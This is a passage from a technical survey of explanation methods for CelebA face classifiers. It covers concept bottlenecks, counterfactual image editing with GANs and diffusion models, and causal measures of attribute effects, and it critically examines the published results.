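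### Fewer corrections, and an answer among the attributes

Checking forty attribute scores for every photograph takes time. The Matryoshka model orders the attributes and has a separate final step for the first eight, the first sixteen, and so on up to the full set, so a user can correct scores from the top of the list and stop early.

To set the order, Chen and colleagues used mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. At each step they added the attribute c with the highest value of

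I(c; target) − average of I(c; c′) over the attributes c′ already chosen

The first term favours attributes that help predict the target, and the second penalises those that repeat information from earlier ones. Lipstick would therefore lose much of its value once Heavy Makeup was on the list. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes if each level of the list is needed sufficiently less often than the one before.

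On CelebA, the model predicted Attractive with 79.4 per cent accuracy using the first eight attributes and 79.6 per cent using all forty. When Chen and colleagues simulated a user by replacing predicted scores with CelebA's labels, accuracy became nearly perfect after three corrections. They conclude that the remaining 37 attributes were effectively redundant.

A simpler explanation is that the bottleneck includes the target itself, since it has forty explanatory attributes and CelebA has only forty in total. The target, Attractive, is first in the published order. Its mutual information with the target is 0.693, the entire uncertainty of a yes/no label split almost evenly. The second attribute confirms the mistake. Once Attractive is on the list, every other attribute shares as much information with the list as with the target, so the two terms in the score cancel and all the remaining attributes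 tie at zero. Second place went to 5 o'Clock Shadow, the first attribute in CelebA's alphabetical order, with a score of 0.0000.

Correcting the top attribute therefore gives the model the answer. Without that attribute, Heavy Makeup would have come first, with a mutual information of 0.12, so knowing it removes only about a sixth of the uncertainty. At that rate, three corrections that don't give away the answer could not come close to perfect accuracy. The CelebA result does not show that a few corrections are enough, although the experiments on birds do not have this problem.

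### Bottlenecks trained on unreliable labels

CelebA's labels are wrong for many necklaces and goatees, and two people could not agree at all on High Cheekbones. A bottleneck trained on such labels arguably still explains its predictions, because its final step computes the target from the attribute scores. A large weight on High Cheekbones is therefore a fact about the model, whatever that score measures. Random errors do limited harm, because the network cannot learn them and may end up more accurate than its labels. If the errors have a pattern, the score will reproduce it, as it should if the aim is to describe this model. An investigator can then test what the score responds to and rename it if necessary.

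The opposite argument is that readers take the words "high cheekbones" literally. If the score mostly detects smiling, the explanation is wrong about the face even though the arithmetic is right. Correction makes this worse, because a user who notices prominent cheekbones on an unsmiling face and changes the score to "yes" has in effect entered "smiling" as an input to the final step. For Big Nose or Oval Face, it is unclear what would count as a correction, since the user would be replacing the annotators' opinion with another. Simulated corrections hide this difficulty because they treat CelebA's labels as the truth and measure how well the model then agrees with the same annotators. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ambiguous attributes limit both the accuracy of a bottleneck and the trust it deserves.

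The first argument holds for the calculation, but an explanation for ordinary readers consists of words, and the second argument holds for those. A bottleneck that relies on Eyeglasses can explain a prediction to these readers, because the label is nearly always right and they will understand it as the annotators did. A bottleneck that relies on High Cheekbones explains a prediction only to someone who already knows what the score measures. The labels don't help with finding that out, so one has to change the face and see whether the score changes too.

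## Editing an attribute in the image and watching the prediction

To test whether a classifier that predicts the Attractive attribute responds to lipstick, one can add lipstick to a photographed face, leave everything else unchanged and run the classifier again. The edited photograph, called a counterfactual image, shows the same person in the same light as the original, whereas two groups of photographs would differ in both. Editing can also produce faces that are rare in CelebA, such as a man with lipstick. However, the edit may change more than the lipstick, because the software that adds it was trained on photographs in which nearly all the wearers are women.

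That software is a generative model, usually a GAN or a diffusion model. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real photographs, until the first network's images pass for real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can make a new picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps.

With a GAN, an edit goes like this:

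1. An encoder turns the photograph into a latent code z, the list of numbers from which the generator G would produce that face.
2. One adds to z a multiple λ of an attribute direction d, learned from CelebA's labels.
3. The generator decodes both codes into pictures, G(z) and G(z + λd).
4. The classifier f scores both pictures, and the difference is the effect of the edit.

Decoding the unedited code as well separates the effect of the edit from reconstruction error, since no encoder reproduces a face exactly. Suppose that the photograph scores 0.80, its reconstruction 0.72 and the version with lipstick 0.65. The edit lowered the score by 0.07. Comparing the edited face with the original photograph would give a drop of 0.15, of which 0.08 would come from the reconstruction.

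### A smile classifier and makeup

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used such edits to audit a classifier of Smiling. Makeup, age and facial hair should make no difference to whether a face is smiling, so any effect they have on the score points to a bias. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on CelebA pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, and it was right about 89.3 per cent of the test faces. Its mistakes differed between groups:

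| Faces | Non-smiling faces called smiling | Smiling faces called not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Heavy Makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No Heavy Makeup | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Young | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| Not Young | 17.7% | 8.2% |
| Goatee | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| No Goatee | 14.7% | 6.7% |

The classifier predicts smiles too often on faces with heavy makeup and misses them on faces with a goatee. But these rows compare different people. In CelebA, smiling and makeup are both more common among women, so a classifier that had learned to associate smiling with women could produce the same figures without responding to makeup at all.

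Denton and colleagues therefore trained a GAN whose latent codes have 128 numbers. They trained the encoder on the GAN's own pictures, for which the correct code is known. For each attribute, they took 800 codes of faces with it and 800 of faces without it, and fitted a linear classifier to four fifths of them to get a direction of length 1. TCAV uses the same method on the classifier's activations instead of the generator's latent space, and in both cases the direction can also pick up whatever accompanies the attribute. To reduce this risk, they balanced Smiling and Male between the two sets, so that the makeup direction, for example, would not contain a smile. For an attribute like 5 o'Clock Shadow, balancing by sex means that both sets must be almost entirely men. The direction then describes stubble on men and may not add stubble to a woman's face.

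They defined two measures. The first concerns the score and the second the prediction y, which is 1 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling":

score sensitivity = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

classification sensitivity = average of y(G(z + d)) − y(G(z))

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in both averages. If makeup changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" for eight faces in a hundred and the opposite way for eight others, the classification sensitivity would be zero. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted the reversals in each direction separately.

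Denton and colleagues ran the test on random faces from the GAN, with λ between −1 and 1. The classifier's average score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the size of the step. Among faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7, the changes were larger and varied more between attributes. This is expected near the threshold, and it means that the bias matters most for people with an ambiguous expression. Predictions reversed even though the edit barely changed how the mouths looked. To check that the classifier does not behave erratically on generated faces, the researchers sampled codes on straight lines between pairs of "smiling" faces. The classifier also labelled 98 per cent of the new faces as smiling.

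The edits often changed more than the intended attribute. Adding or removing makeup sometimes added or removed a beard, or altered the length or colour of the hair, despite the balancing. A classifier that is highly sensitive to the makeup direction may therefore be responding to makeup or to the beard that disappeared. Denton and colleagues propose to settle this by asking people which differences they see between the two pictures, but they left that study for later and judged by eye that the mouths had stayed the same. They also warn against interpreting the edits causally. The makeup direction changes hair because makeup and hair are correlated in the photographs, and the generator does not model cause and effect.

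They decided not to edit Male. The label treats gender as binary and obvious at a glance, and an edit based on it would change a bundle of traits that celebrities of each sex tend to have. They argue that publishing such pictures risks endorsing the view that men and women *should* look like that. Omitting the edit also takes little away from the explanation, even for an auditor who wants to test the effect of sex. Editing the beard, makeup and hair separately is more informative, because if one edit changes all three and the score moves, nobody can tell which of them moved it.

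### What must be absent and what must be present

Denton and colleagues chose an attribute and measured its effect. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) started from the prediction and searched for additions that would change it. Their classifier was a 50-layer ResNet that sorts CelebA faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. They used eleven explanatory attributes: High Cheekbones, Narrow Eyes, Oval Face, Bags Under Eyes, Heavy Makeup, Wearing Lipstick, Bangs and four hair colours. They left out Young, Male and Smiling because these attributes define the classes and would be useless as explanations.

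This kind of explanation has two parts. The "pertinent negatives" are attributes that must be absent for the prediction to hold, such as grey hair when a face is classified as young. The "pertinent positives" are parts of the picture that must be present.

To find what must be absent, the method searches for a new face δ, close to the original face x, that makes the following sum as small as possible. Here gᵢ is the attribute predictor's score for attribute i:

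γ · Σ max(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(δ), 0) + β · Σ |gᵢ(δ)| − c · min(margin, κ) + η · ‖x − δ‖² + ν · ‖z(x) − z(δ)‖²

The γ term penalises removing attributes, which steers the search towards adding them. The β term penalises having many attributes. The method rewards the margin by which the best-scoring other class beats the original one, up to a limit of κ. The last two terms keep the new face close to the old one in both pixels and latent code.

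In one example, the prediction for a smiling young woman changed to "old" when the search made her face more oval. The prediction for an unsmiling old man changed to "smiling" when it raised his cheekbones. For an unsmiling young woman, the search changed the predicted class to male by giving her hair a single colour and removing her bangs. Removing the bangs breaks the rule that attributes may only be added. This can happen because the rule is only a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum outweighs.

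The explanation also depends on the weights in the search objective. For a smiling young man, Luss and colleagues first required only that the latent code stay close to the original. The search added a second hair colour, makeup and bangs, and the classifier labelled the result an old, smiling woman. When they also required few added attributes, a single addition changed the prediction to a young man who was not smiling. Both edits change the prediction, so neither explanation is false. But a man who asks why the classifier put him in his class could get either of two unrelated answers, depending on weights he never sees.

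A more serious problem is how the method names what it has added. Its predictor for Bangs was correct on 93.0 per cent of 1,000 test faces and its predictor for High Cheekbones on 84.5 per cent, but its predictor for Oval Face was correct on only 63.7 per cent. The human evaluators of Terhörst and colleagues did no better. Yet "more oval" appears in the explanations of two of the five faces that Luss and colleagues discuss in detail. In one of these, the edit turned an unsmiling face into a smiling one, and they suggest that raising the cheeks makes a face more oval. That may be true, but it is at least as likely that the predictor for Oval Face partly detects smiles, in which case the explanation is the circular one they wanted to avoid. The edit does change the prediction, but the description of the edit comes from a model that is wrong more than a third of the time.

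To find the parts that must be present, the method divides the photograph into 200 patches and looks for the smallest set that gives the same prediction when the rest are blanked out. It needed 16 patches on average. LIME selected 75, and LIME's patches reproduced the original prediction for only 30 per cent of the faces. The age prediction seemed to depend on patches of skin, the sex prediction on patches of hair, and the smile prediction on the mouth. For people who were not smiling, the selected patches left out the mouth, so the classifier may predict "not smiling" by default when it detects no smile. These results show only locations, so they have the same limits as a heat map.

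Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate the explanations. Their method scored slightly higher than LIME and Grad-CAM, mainly because it names the attributes that must be absent. The participants could not have known whether the named attributes were correct, so the ratings measure how much people like being told an attribute.

### Changing as few attributes as possible

If several edits can reverse a prediction, a natural choice is the one that changes the fewest attributes. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, published such a method in October 2026. One of its networks proposes a new value for every feature, so as to move the example into the other class. A second network then produces a gate g for each feature:

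new value = (1 − g) × old value + g × proposed value

During training, each gate can take any value between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes it towards 0 as long as the prediction still changes. When the method produces an explanation, it rounds each gate to 0 or 1, so a feature whose gate is 0 keeps exactly its old value. Earlier methods mostly penalised large changes, which leaves many small ones.

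FlowCF is mainly a method for tabular data. On six tabular datasets, three of them about incomes or loans, it changed 29 per cent of the numerical features on average, while the best of six rival methods changed 89 per cent. But it reversed only 93.9 per cent of the predictions, while two of the rivals reversed all of them.

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi also tried FlowCF on two faces from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of part of CelebA. Their image editor has six controls: bangs, glasses, hair, young, male and smile. To get the first face classified as male, FlowCF changed only the "male" control. Another method also turned the blonde hair black, and two others made the person look older. To get the second face classified as young, FlowCF again changed one control, while several other methods also made the face more feminine. Those methods had learned correlations in CelebA, where men are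 rarely blond and tend to be older.

Two faces can illustrate the method but not test it. Showing that a classifier of Male responds to a control called "male" is also close to circular, and Luss and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation from the start. The number of changed controls is a poor measure of how much the picture changed, because the "male" control may alter the jaw, the eyebrows and the makeup at once. A short explanation can also leave out real influences. If a classifier predicts "old" whenever it detects grey hair or glasses, the sparsest edit that changes the prediction for a young face adds only one of them, so the explanation omits the other. That is enough for someone who wants to know how to change a decision, but not for an auditor who wants to know everything the classifier responds to.

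### A beard on a woman's face

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi treat it as a fault when an edit also changes correlated traits. Other researchers consider it an advantage, and the disagreement is sharpest when the data contain almost no examples of the desired face. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues tried to add beards to the women in CelebA with two diffusion methods. Both methods add noise to the photograph and then remove it, steering the picture towards the new attribute as they go.

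L-DVCE, the older method, uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the image at each step so that the classifier's score for the attribute rises. C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues designed, has a concept bottleneck inside the diffusion network, where the user switches an attribute from 0 to 1. A mask confines the changes to the regions that matter most for the attribute.

Both methods could add a smile. A classifier detected one in 99.8 per cent of L-DVCE's pictures and 97.9 per cent of C-VCE's, although L-DVCE gave some people glowing teeth. When the task was to add a beard to women, L-DVCE changed the classifier's answer to "beard" for 74.8 per cent of them, but it pasted on facial hair with visible artefacts. C-VCE changed the answer for 1.3 per cent. Oueslati and colleagues consider this low figure a strength of their method, C-VCE, because it has learned which attributes occur together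 and does not produce combinations that contradict the data.

There are good reasons for that view. A classifier trained on CelebA has seen hardly any women with beards, so its score for one may mean very little. L-DVCE adds to the problem because it follows a classifier's gradient, which can raise the score through pixel changes that no viewer would call a beard. Something similar happens in adversarial examples, where an invisible change to a picture reverses the prediction. Some of the 74.8 per cent may be of this kind. Edits that stay close to real photographs are less prone to this problem, and they are enough for someone who only wants to know how the classifier treats people like those in CelebA.

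But an explanation is supposed to describe the classifier, and an auditor can only separate the effect of a beard from that of being a man by looking at faces that have one without the other. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a beard lowers a woman's score for Attractive. C-VCE returns pictures without beards, the score barely moves, and the auditor concludes that beards make no difference, even though no beard was tested. The 1.3 per cent reflects which celebrities are in the dataset. Oueslati and colleagues call the combination a "statistical impossibility", which is too strong, since some women have facial hair, and an audit for unfair treatment ought to include them.

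It is also doubtful that C-VCE left the women's faces unchanged. The average change per pixel was 0.0182, compared with 0.0156 when the same method added a smile. The settings may have differed, and passing a picture through the network always changes it a little. Still, the pictures changed without gaining a beard that the classifier could recognise. One illustration labels C-VCE's result as a man with a beard, which fits badly with the claim that the method preserved the original. If the edit altered signs of sex instead, an explanation would wrongly attribute their effect to the beard. Oueslati and colleagues had a similar problem when they used C-VCE to make women male. The method kept the women's long hair, which some men in CelebA have, but removed their makeup, so any effect attributed to Male would include the effect of removing makeup.

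L-DVCE can therefore be used to answer the right question, though with poor pictures, whereas the better pictures from C-VCE are suited to a different question. Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ in much the same way. For explaining a classifier, it seems better to force the edit, have people look at the results, and discard the pictures with artefacts or without a recognisable beard. If few usable pictures remain, the effect should be reported as unknown and never entered in a table as zero.

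### Influences that no label names

All these edits begin with a list of attributes, but a classifier may rely on something not on the list. Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, looked for such influences in classifiers of Attractive, Big Lips and Smiling, without using any other CelebA labels. They compressed the activations of a late layer into a string of zeros and ones, then flipped the string to change the prediction, which worked for 92 to 99 per cent of the faces, depending on the task. A generator drew a face from the activations before and after the flip, and the researchers compared the two.

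The face became older for Attractive, changed sex for Smiling, and changed skin colour for Big Lips. Pale Skin is CelebA's only label for skin colour, and someone choosing attributes to explain Big Lips might well not have thought of skin colour.

Gat and colleagues checked these findings on real photographs with an editor that follows written prompts. Changing one person's skin colour raised the score for Big Lips from 0.26 to 0.68. But the prompts were "black person" and "white person", and the editor may have changed the lips as well as the skin. If it did, the higher score may simply have reflected bigger lips. In a more convincing check, they trained two classifiers of Smiling, one on photographs in which smiling went with being a woman and the other on photographs in which it went with being a man. The drawn face for "smiling" looked feminine for the first classifier and masculine for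 the second, so the method recovered a bias the researchers had planted.

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which finds many separate attributes instead of one overall change. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN with thousands of internal "style" numbers, many of which each control a single visible trait. Lang and colleagues trained the GAN together with the classifier they wanted to explain. The GAN's copy of a photograph had to look like the original and get the same score from the classifier, so the GAN could not leave out details that affected the score.

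To find attributes, the method then takes a set of images that the classifier does not put in the target class. It shifts each style number up and down in every image and records the average change in the score for that class. It keeps the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It ignores any number that raises the score whether it is shifted up or down, since such a number has no consistent meaning.

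Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers of perceived gender and perceived age, using FFHQ, a face dataset separate from CelebA. Changing at most ten of the discovered attributes reversed the prediction for 83.2 per cent of 1,000 images for gender and 93.9 per cent for age. An ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier, did nearly as well, at 82.7 and 93.0 per cent, so the success on faces came mostly from the search for attributes. Training with the classifier mattered far more for retinal scans, where it raised the rate from 0 to 100 per cent, because the ordinary generator had left out the signs of disease.

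DiffEx, the method in *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), does not need a new generator for each classifier. Kazimi and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few pictures and asked it for a list of attributes ordered from broad to narrow, for example from facial hair to beards to particular kinds of beard. A text-to-image diffusion model then edits sample photographs to show each attribute, and the classifier scores the results. To save time, DiffEx tests the broad groups first, keeps those with the largest effects, and then tests their subtypes. It keeps a subtype only if the subtype scores higher than its group.

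The table lists what the two methods found, starting with the most influential attribute. The figures for DiffEx are average changes in the score.

| StylEx, perceived gender | StylEx, perceived age | DiffEx, perceived age |
|---|---|---|
| Stubble | Skin pigmentation | Eyebrows (0.74) |
| Moustache | Eyebrow thickness | Makeup (0.50) |
| Lipstick | Glasses | Moustache (0.47) |
| Eyebrow thickness | Dark or white hair | Teeth (0.44) |
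| Nose width | Lip thickness and position | Lip volume (0.37) |
| Eye makeup | Bangs | Headwear (0.33) |
| Bangs | Eye makeup | Lip colour (0.25) |
| Raised eyebrows | Dark or white facial hair | Beard (0.15) |

Many of these attributes have a rough equivalent in CelebA, such as Bushy Eyebrows for thick eyebrows, but skin pigmentation, headbands and beard colour do not. DiffEx also separates subtypes that CelebA groups together. For example, the classifier rated faces as older with a Balbo beard, which has no sideburns, than with a full beard. Some attributes had more effect in combination. Grey hair and glasses together raised the predicted age more than either did alone.

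The two teams explained different classifiers, so their lists of attributes for age could differ even if both methods were perfect. Skin pigmentation's absence from DiffEx's list, when it tops the other, therefore does not show that DiffEx overlooked it. The sizes of DiffEx's effects are also somewhat suspect. If the scores are probabilities, changing the eyebrows moved the average prediction by three quarters of the scale, which is hard to believe unless the edit altered other parts of the face. Fifty participants compared the pictures before and after editing and gave the face edits only 3.2 out of 5 for changing only the intended attribute. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects may influence the scores.

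They also offer some evidence that the discovered attributes mattered. They added 100 edited faces to the training data of two other classifiers and retrained them. The age classifier's accuracy on people with bangs rose from 68 to 96 per cent, and the gender classifier's accuracy on people with makeup rose from 91 to 95 per cent. The large improvement for bangs is consistent with the age classifier having used them as a shortcut.

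*Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) stresses that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". Thin eyebrows raise a score for youth, for example, but this does not mean that young people have thin eyebrows. The same caution applies to every edit described here. StylEx has also been hard to check independently because the training code was missing, so the replication study *[Re] Explaining in Style* had to rebuild the method from scratch.

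### Who names the change

CelebA's attributes have names from the start, so one can at least measure how often people apply them differently. StylEx produces a style number, such as 4,000, and somebody has to look at the pictures and decide what it does. The researchers chose the names in the table. The change they called "skin pigmentation" could also be a tan, age spots or different lighting, and each would suggest a different fault in the classifier.

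Lang and colleagues showed people two animations of the same attribute and asked them to pick a third that matched. For the face attributes, people chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, so the changes look consistent from one face to the next. Other participants described a change in one to four words, and their descriptions shared a word for every attribute but one.

People can use the same word for an attribute while describing different changes. In the supplementary material to *Explaining in Style*, all six people who described one of the age attributes mentioned glasses. One wrote "bigger glasses", another "glasses become smaller" and a third "eyeglasses become narrow", while the researchers call the attribute "Add/Remove Glasses". The animations flicker back and forth, which explains why people disagreed about the direction, but not why some described a change in size rather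 than glasses being added or removed. Their agreement on "glasses" therefore doesn't establish whether the classifier responds to the presence of glasses or to large frames.

In DiffEx, GPT-4 names the attributes before any editing takes place. This may not avoid the problem, because each name describes what the researchers asked the image model to draw, and the model may have drawn something else. Kazimi and colleagues report that people correctly identified the edited attribute of a bird 88.4 per cent of the time with DiffEx and 76.5 per cent with StylEx. However, participants saw DiffEx's pictures with the name of the attribute and then had to choose that attribute from four options, while StylEx's pictures came without a name. The comparison therefore mostly shows that people can recognise a name they have just read. In a fairer test, the researchers would hide the name, let people describe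 the change in their own words, and publish the full range of answers with the score.

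## Attributes as causes: average effect, necessity and sufficiency

An edited photograph shows how one face's score responds to one changed attribute. Describing the classifier means summarising thousands of such responses. For a classifier of Attractive that responds to makeup, one can ask how much makeup changes its predictions on average, how many people classed "attractive" would lose that label without their makeup, or how many of those classed "not attractive" would gain it by putting some on. The three answers can differ widely for the same classifier. They also depend on what else changes when somebody puts on makeup or grows older, so answering these questions requires a model of how the attributes influence one another.

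### Three measures of one effect

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(C = 1) means setting attribute C to "present" in every face, whatever its value was before. C = 1 without the "do" means selecting the faces that already have it. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect as a difference between two averages:

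causal concept effect = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

Here f is the classifier's output and E its average over the images. The other two measures concern the prediction ŷ, which is 1 for "attractive" and 0 for "not attractive":

necessity = P(ŷ would be 0 if C were set to 0 | C = 1 and ŷ = 1)

sufficiency = P(ŷ would be 1 if C were set to 1 | C = 0 and ŷ = 0)

The probability of necessity is the share of people with the attribute and the favourable answer who would lose that answer without the attribute. The probability of sufficiency is the share of people with neither the attribute nor the favourable answer who would get that answer if they acquired the attribute.

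Suppose that 1,000 faces fall into four groups according to how the classifier responds to makeup, and that half of each group wears it.

| Faces | Prediction with makeup | Prediction without makeup |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | attractive | attractive |
| 450 | not attractive | not attractive |
| 200 | attractive | not attractive |
| 50 | not attractive | attractive |

The classifier would call 500 of the 1,000 people attractive if everyone wore makeup and 350 if no one did, so the average effect is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. Of the people with makeup, 250 are classed as attractive (150 from the first row and 100 from the third). Removing the makeup would change the prediction for 100 of them, so necessity is 100/250 = 0.40. Of the people without makeup, 325 are classed as not attractive (225 from the second row and 100 from the third). Adding makeup would change the prediction for 100 of them, so sufficiency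 is 100/325 ≈ 0.31.

The average effect is smaller because it counts all 1,000 people, most of whom get the same prediction either way, and because it subtracts the 50 whom makeup harms from the 200 whom it helps. Necessity and sufficiency leave out those 50. To include them, one has to ask how often removing makeup would help. It would help 25 of the 250 people with makeup who are classed as not attractive, or 0.10.

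Necessity and sufficiency also depend on who wears makeup. Suppose that 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second wear it, and the other two groups are unchanged. The classifier is the same and the average effect is still 0.15, but necessity falls to 0.29 and sufficiency to 0.22. Comparing people with and without makeup would now give a difference of 0.59, about four times the average effect.

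When f is a score instead of a yes/no answer, an attribute can have a large average effect but zero necessity. If makeup raises every score from 0.6 to 0.9, its average effect is 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, its necessity is zero because every score is above the threshold with or without makeup.

### Measuring the average effect where the answer is known

Goyal and colleagues first measured the effect on pictures that they could redraw. In the simplest dataset, each picture contains one red or green bar, and the classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The researchers could redraw any test picture in the other colour, with the bar's position and width unchanged, and average the resulting changes in the score to get the true effect of colour on the classifier. When 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the true effect was zero,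 because the network had learned to ignore colour despite its correlation with orientation.

They built a harder dataset by pasting the same object, at the same size and position, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, so they could again make each picture with and without the object. In a third dataset of handwritten digits, they controlled the colour of each digit.

They then estimated the same effects with a variational autoencoder trained to generate pictures with a chosen value of the attribute. In one version of the method, the autoencoder generates both pictures of each pair from the same latent code. In the other, it generates only the altered picture, and they compare the classifier's score for that picture with its score for the original. The table shows the two estimates alongside the true effect and a simple comparison of pictures with and without the attribute. The percentages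 are the share of each class in the training data that has the attribute.

| Training data | True effect | Both pictures generated | Original and generated picture | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars: 60% of horizontal, 40% of vertical | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bars: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object: 60% of bathrooms, 40% of showers | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
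| Pasted object: 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Blond hair: 60% of women, 40% of men | unknown (0.049) | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| Blond hair: 99% and 1% | unknown (0.523) | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

The plain comparison overstates the effect in every row. Generating both pictures gives an estimate close to the true effect wherever it is known. The other version finds only about half of the effect in the two strongly unbalanced datasets, perhaps because its comparison includes the generator's reconstruction error.

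The last two rows are for classifiers of Male trained on selections from CelebA. No real photographs show the same face with only the hair colour changed, so the figures in brackets come from StarGAN, an image editor. The estimates in the fourth column agree closely with StarGAN's, but this is weaker evidence than the rows above provide. Both generators learned from CelebA, where blond hair is correlated with being a woman, so both may change other signs of sex along with the hair. The close agreement is also odd because the same version missed half of the effect where the true effect was known.

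Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for use when the true effect is unknown. An attribute identical to the target should have a large effect, and a randomly assigned attribute should have none. On the coloured digits, the identical attribute had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and the random attribute had an effect of 0.003. These checks can reveal a useless generator, but they cannot show that the generator has separated hair colour from sex.

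The definition assumes that one can set an attribute and leave all the others as they are. Goyal and colleagues note that this fails for attributes that exclude each other, such as Bald and Bangs in CelebA. A related problem is that setting Blond Hair to "absent" doesn't determine whether the hair becomes black, brown or grey, and a classifier may respond differently to each.

### Necessity and sufficiency from shifted latent codes

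In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) estimated necessity and sufficiency for a CelebA classifier of Attractive, using six explanatory attributes: Blond Hair, Heavy Makeup, Bald, Mustache, Young and Male. They trained a small network, the shift predictor, to compute a new latent code for each face, rather than adding a fixed direction to the old one. The network takes the old code z and the desired attribute values and outputs a new code ẑ, from which StyleGAN2 generates the altered face.

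To train it, Alipour and colleagues drew random codes and random attribute values and minimised

error in the requested attributes + γ · ‖ẑ − z‖

The first term uses an attribute predictor trained on CelebA to check whether the new picture has the requested attributes, so no person has to label the generated faces. The second term keeps the new face close to the old one, and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

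They applied the method to 200 generated faces. Among faces classed as not attractive, adding makeup or youth, or reducing maleness or baldness, was most often sufficient to reverse the prediction. Among those classed as attractive, adding baldness or a moustache most often reversed it. The researchers report the baldness result as a high necessity for *increasing* Bald, meaning that not becoming balder was necessary for staying "attractive".

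With 200 faces, the scores are rough. If half the faces were classed as attractive, a necessity score of 0.40 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from sampling alone. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the six attributes are independent, when Heavy Makeup and Male are strongly correlated in CelebA. The training penalty applies only to the requested attributes, so the shift predictor can also make a face more feminine when asked to add makeup. Alipour and colleagues see other attributes change in their pictures and consider this an advantage because the results look more realistic. That is hard to reconcile with a causal model in which makeup and sex are independent. They concede that the method "does not effectively disentangle the effects between attributes" and propose to learn a model of how the attributes affect one another.

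### A causal model of grey hair

Bjøru and colleagues built their explanations around such a causal model of the attributes, which they combined with the classifier and an image editor, StarGAN. The causal model begins with a graph, in which an arrow from Young to Gray Hair means that age influences whether hair is grey. The researchers used software to propose links between attributes that depend on each other in CelebA's labels, and a large language model to set the direction of each arrow. They also imposed some constraints themselves, such as making Young and Gender independent. The two are correlated in CelebA, but the researchers attributed that correlation to the choice of photographs.

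In the graph for their age classifier, Gender and Young both influence Gray Hair, Young influences Glasses, and Gender influences Makeup. Nothing in the graph depends on Gray Hair, so an edit to grey hair changes no other attribute. Its sufficiency is then just the share of faces whose prediction the edit reverses, and the causal model plays no part in it. The overall figure of 0.318, given earlier, conceals a large difference between men and women:

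| Faces called young, without grey hair | Number | Probability that grey hair is sufficient for "old" |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 519 | 0.580 |
| Men with glasses | 43 | 0.814 |
| Men without glasses | 476 | 0.559 |
| All women | 986 | 0.181 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 0.400 |
| Women without glasses | 971 | 0.177 |

The figure for women with glasses is six faces out of fifteen, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.68. The difference between men and women is far too large to be due to chance. It may reflect the classifier or how convincingly the editor draws grey hair on each sex, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

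The causal model matters when one edits an attribute that influences others. Making somebody older should sometimes make the hair grey too, but how often? The answer comes from a structural equation, a rule that fixes the value of Gray Hair from age, sex and unobserved background factors. With two yes/no causes there are sixteen possible rules. Bjøru and colleagues allowed five of them and chose their shares to match CelebA's labels:

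| Rule for Gray Hair | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 0.774 |
| Grey only if an older man | 0.151 |
| Grey if old, whether man or woman | 0.071 |
| Grey if a man of any age or an older woman | 0.003 |
| Always grey | 0.001 |

A young woman without grey hair cannot follow the last rule but could follow any of the others. If she were older, she would have grey hair under the third or fourth rule, so the probability is (0.071 + 0.003) / 0.999, or about 0.07. A young man without grey hair cannot follow either of the last two rules, and the probability that he would have grey hair if he were older is (0.151 + 0.071) / 0.996, or about 0.22. Both probabilities are low for real people, and Bjøru and colleagues point out that they reflect how few people in CelebA have grey hair.

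Bjøru and colleagues use such figures in their explanation for the woman whom the classifier still called young after the editor had aged her. It called her old when the older version also had grey hair, glasses or both. The probability that ageing her would be sufficient for "old" is therefore the probability that her older self would have at least one of the two, which they put at 0.121. Treating all the attributes as independent would make this probability zero, because ageing her would then never add grey hair or glasses.

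Across all faces that were young and classified as young, ageing was sufficient for the classification "old" with probability 0.972. This is close to a test of accuracy. It shows that the classifier's age labels mostly match the editor's, but it doesn't show which signs of age the classifier uses.

### Makeup and a pointier nose

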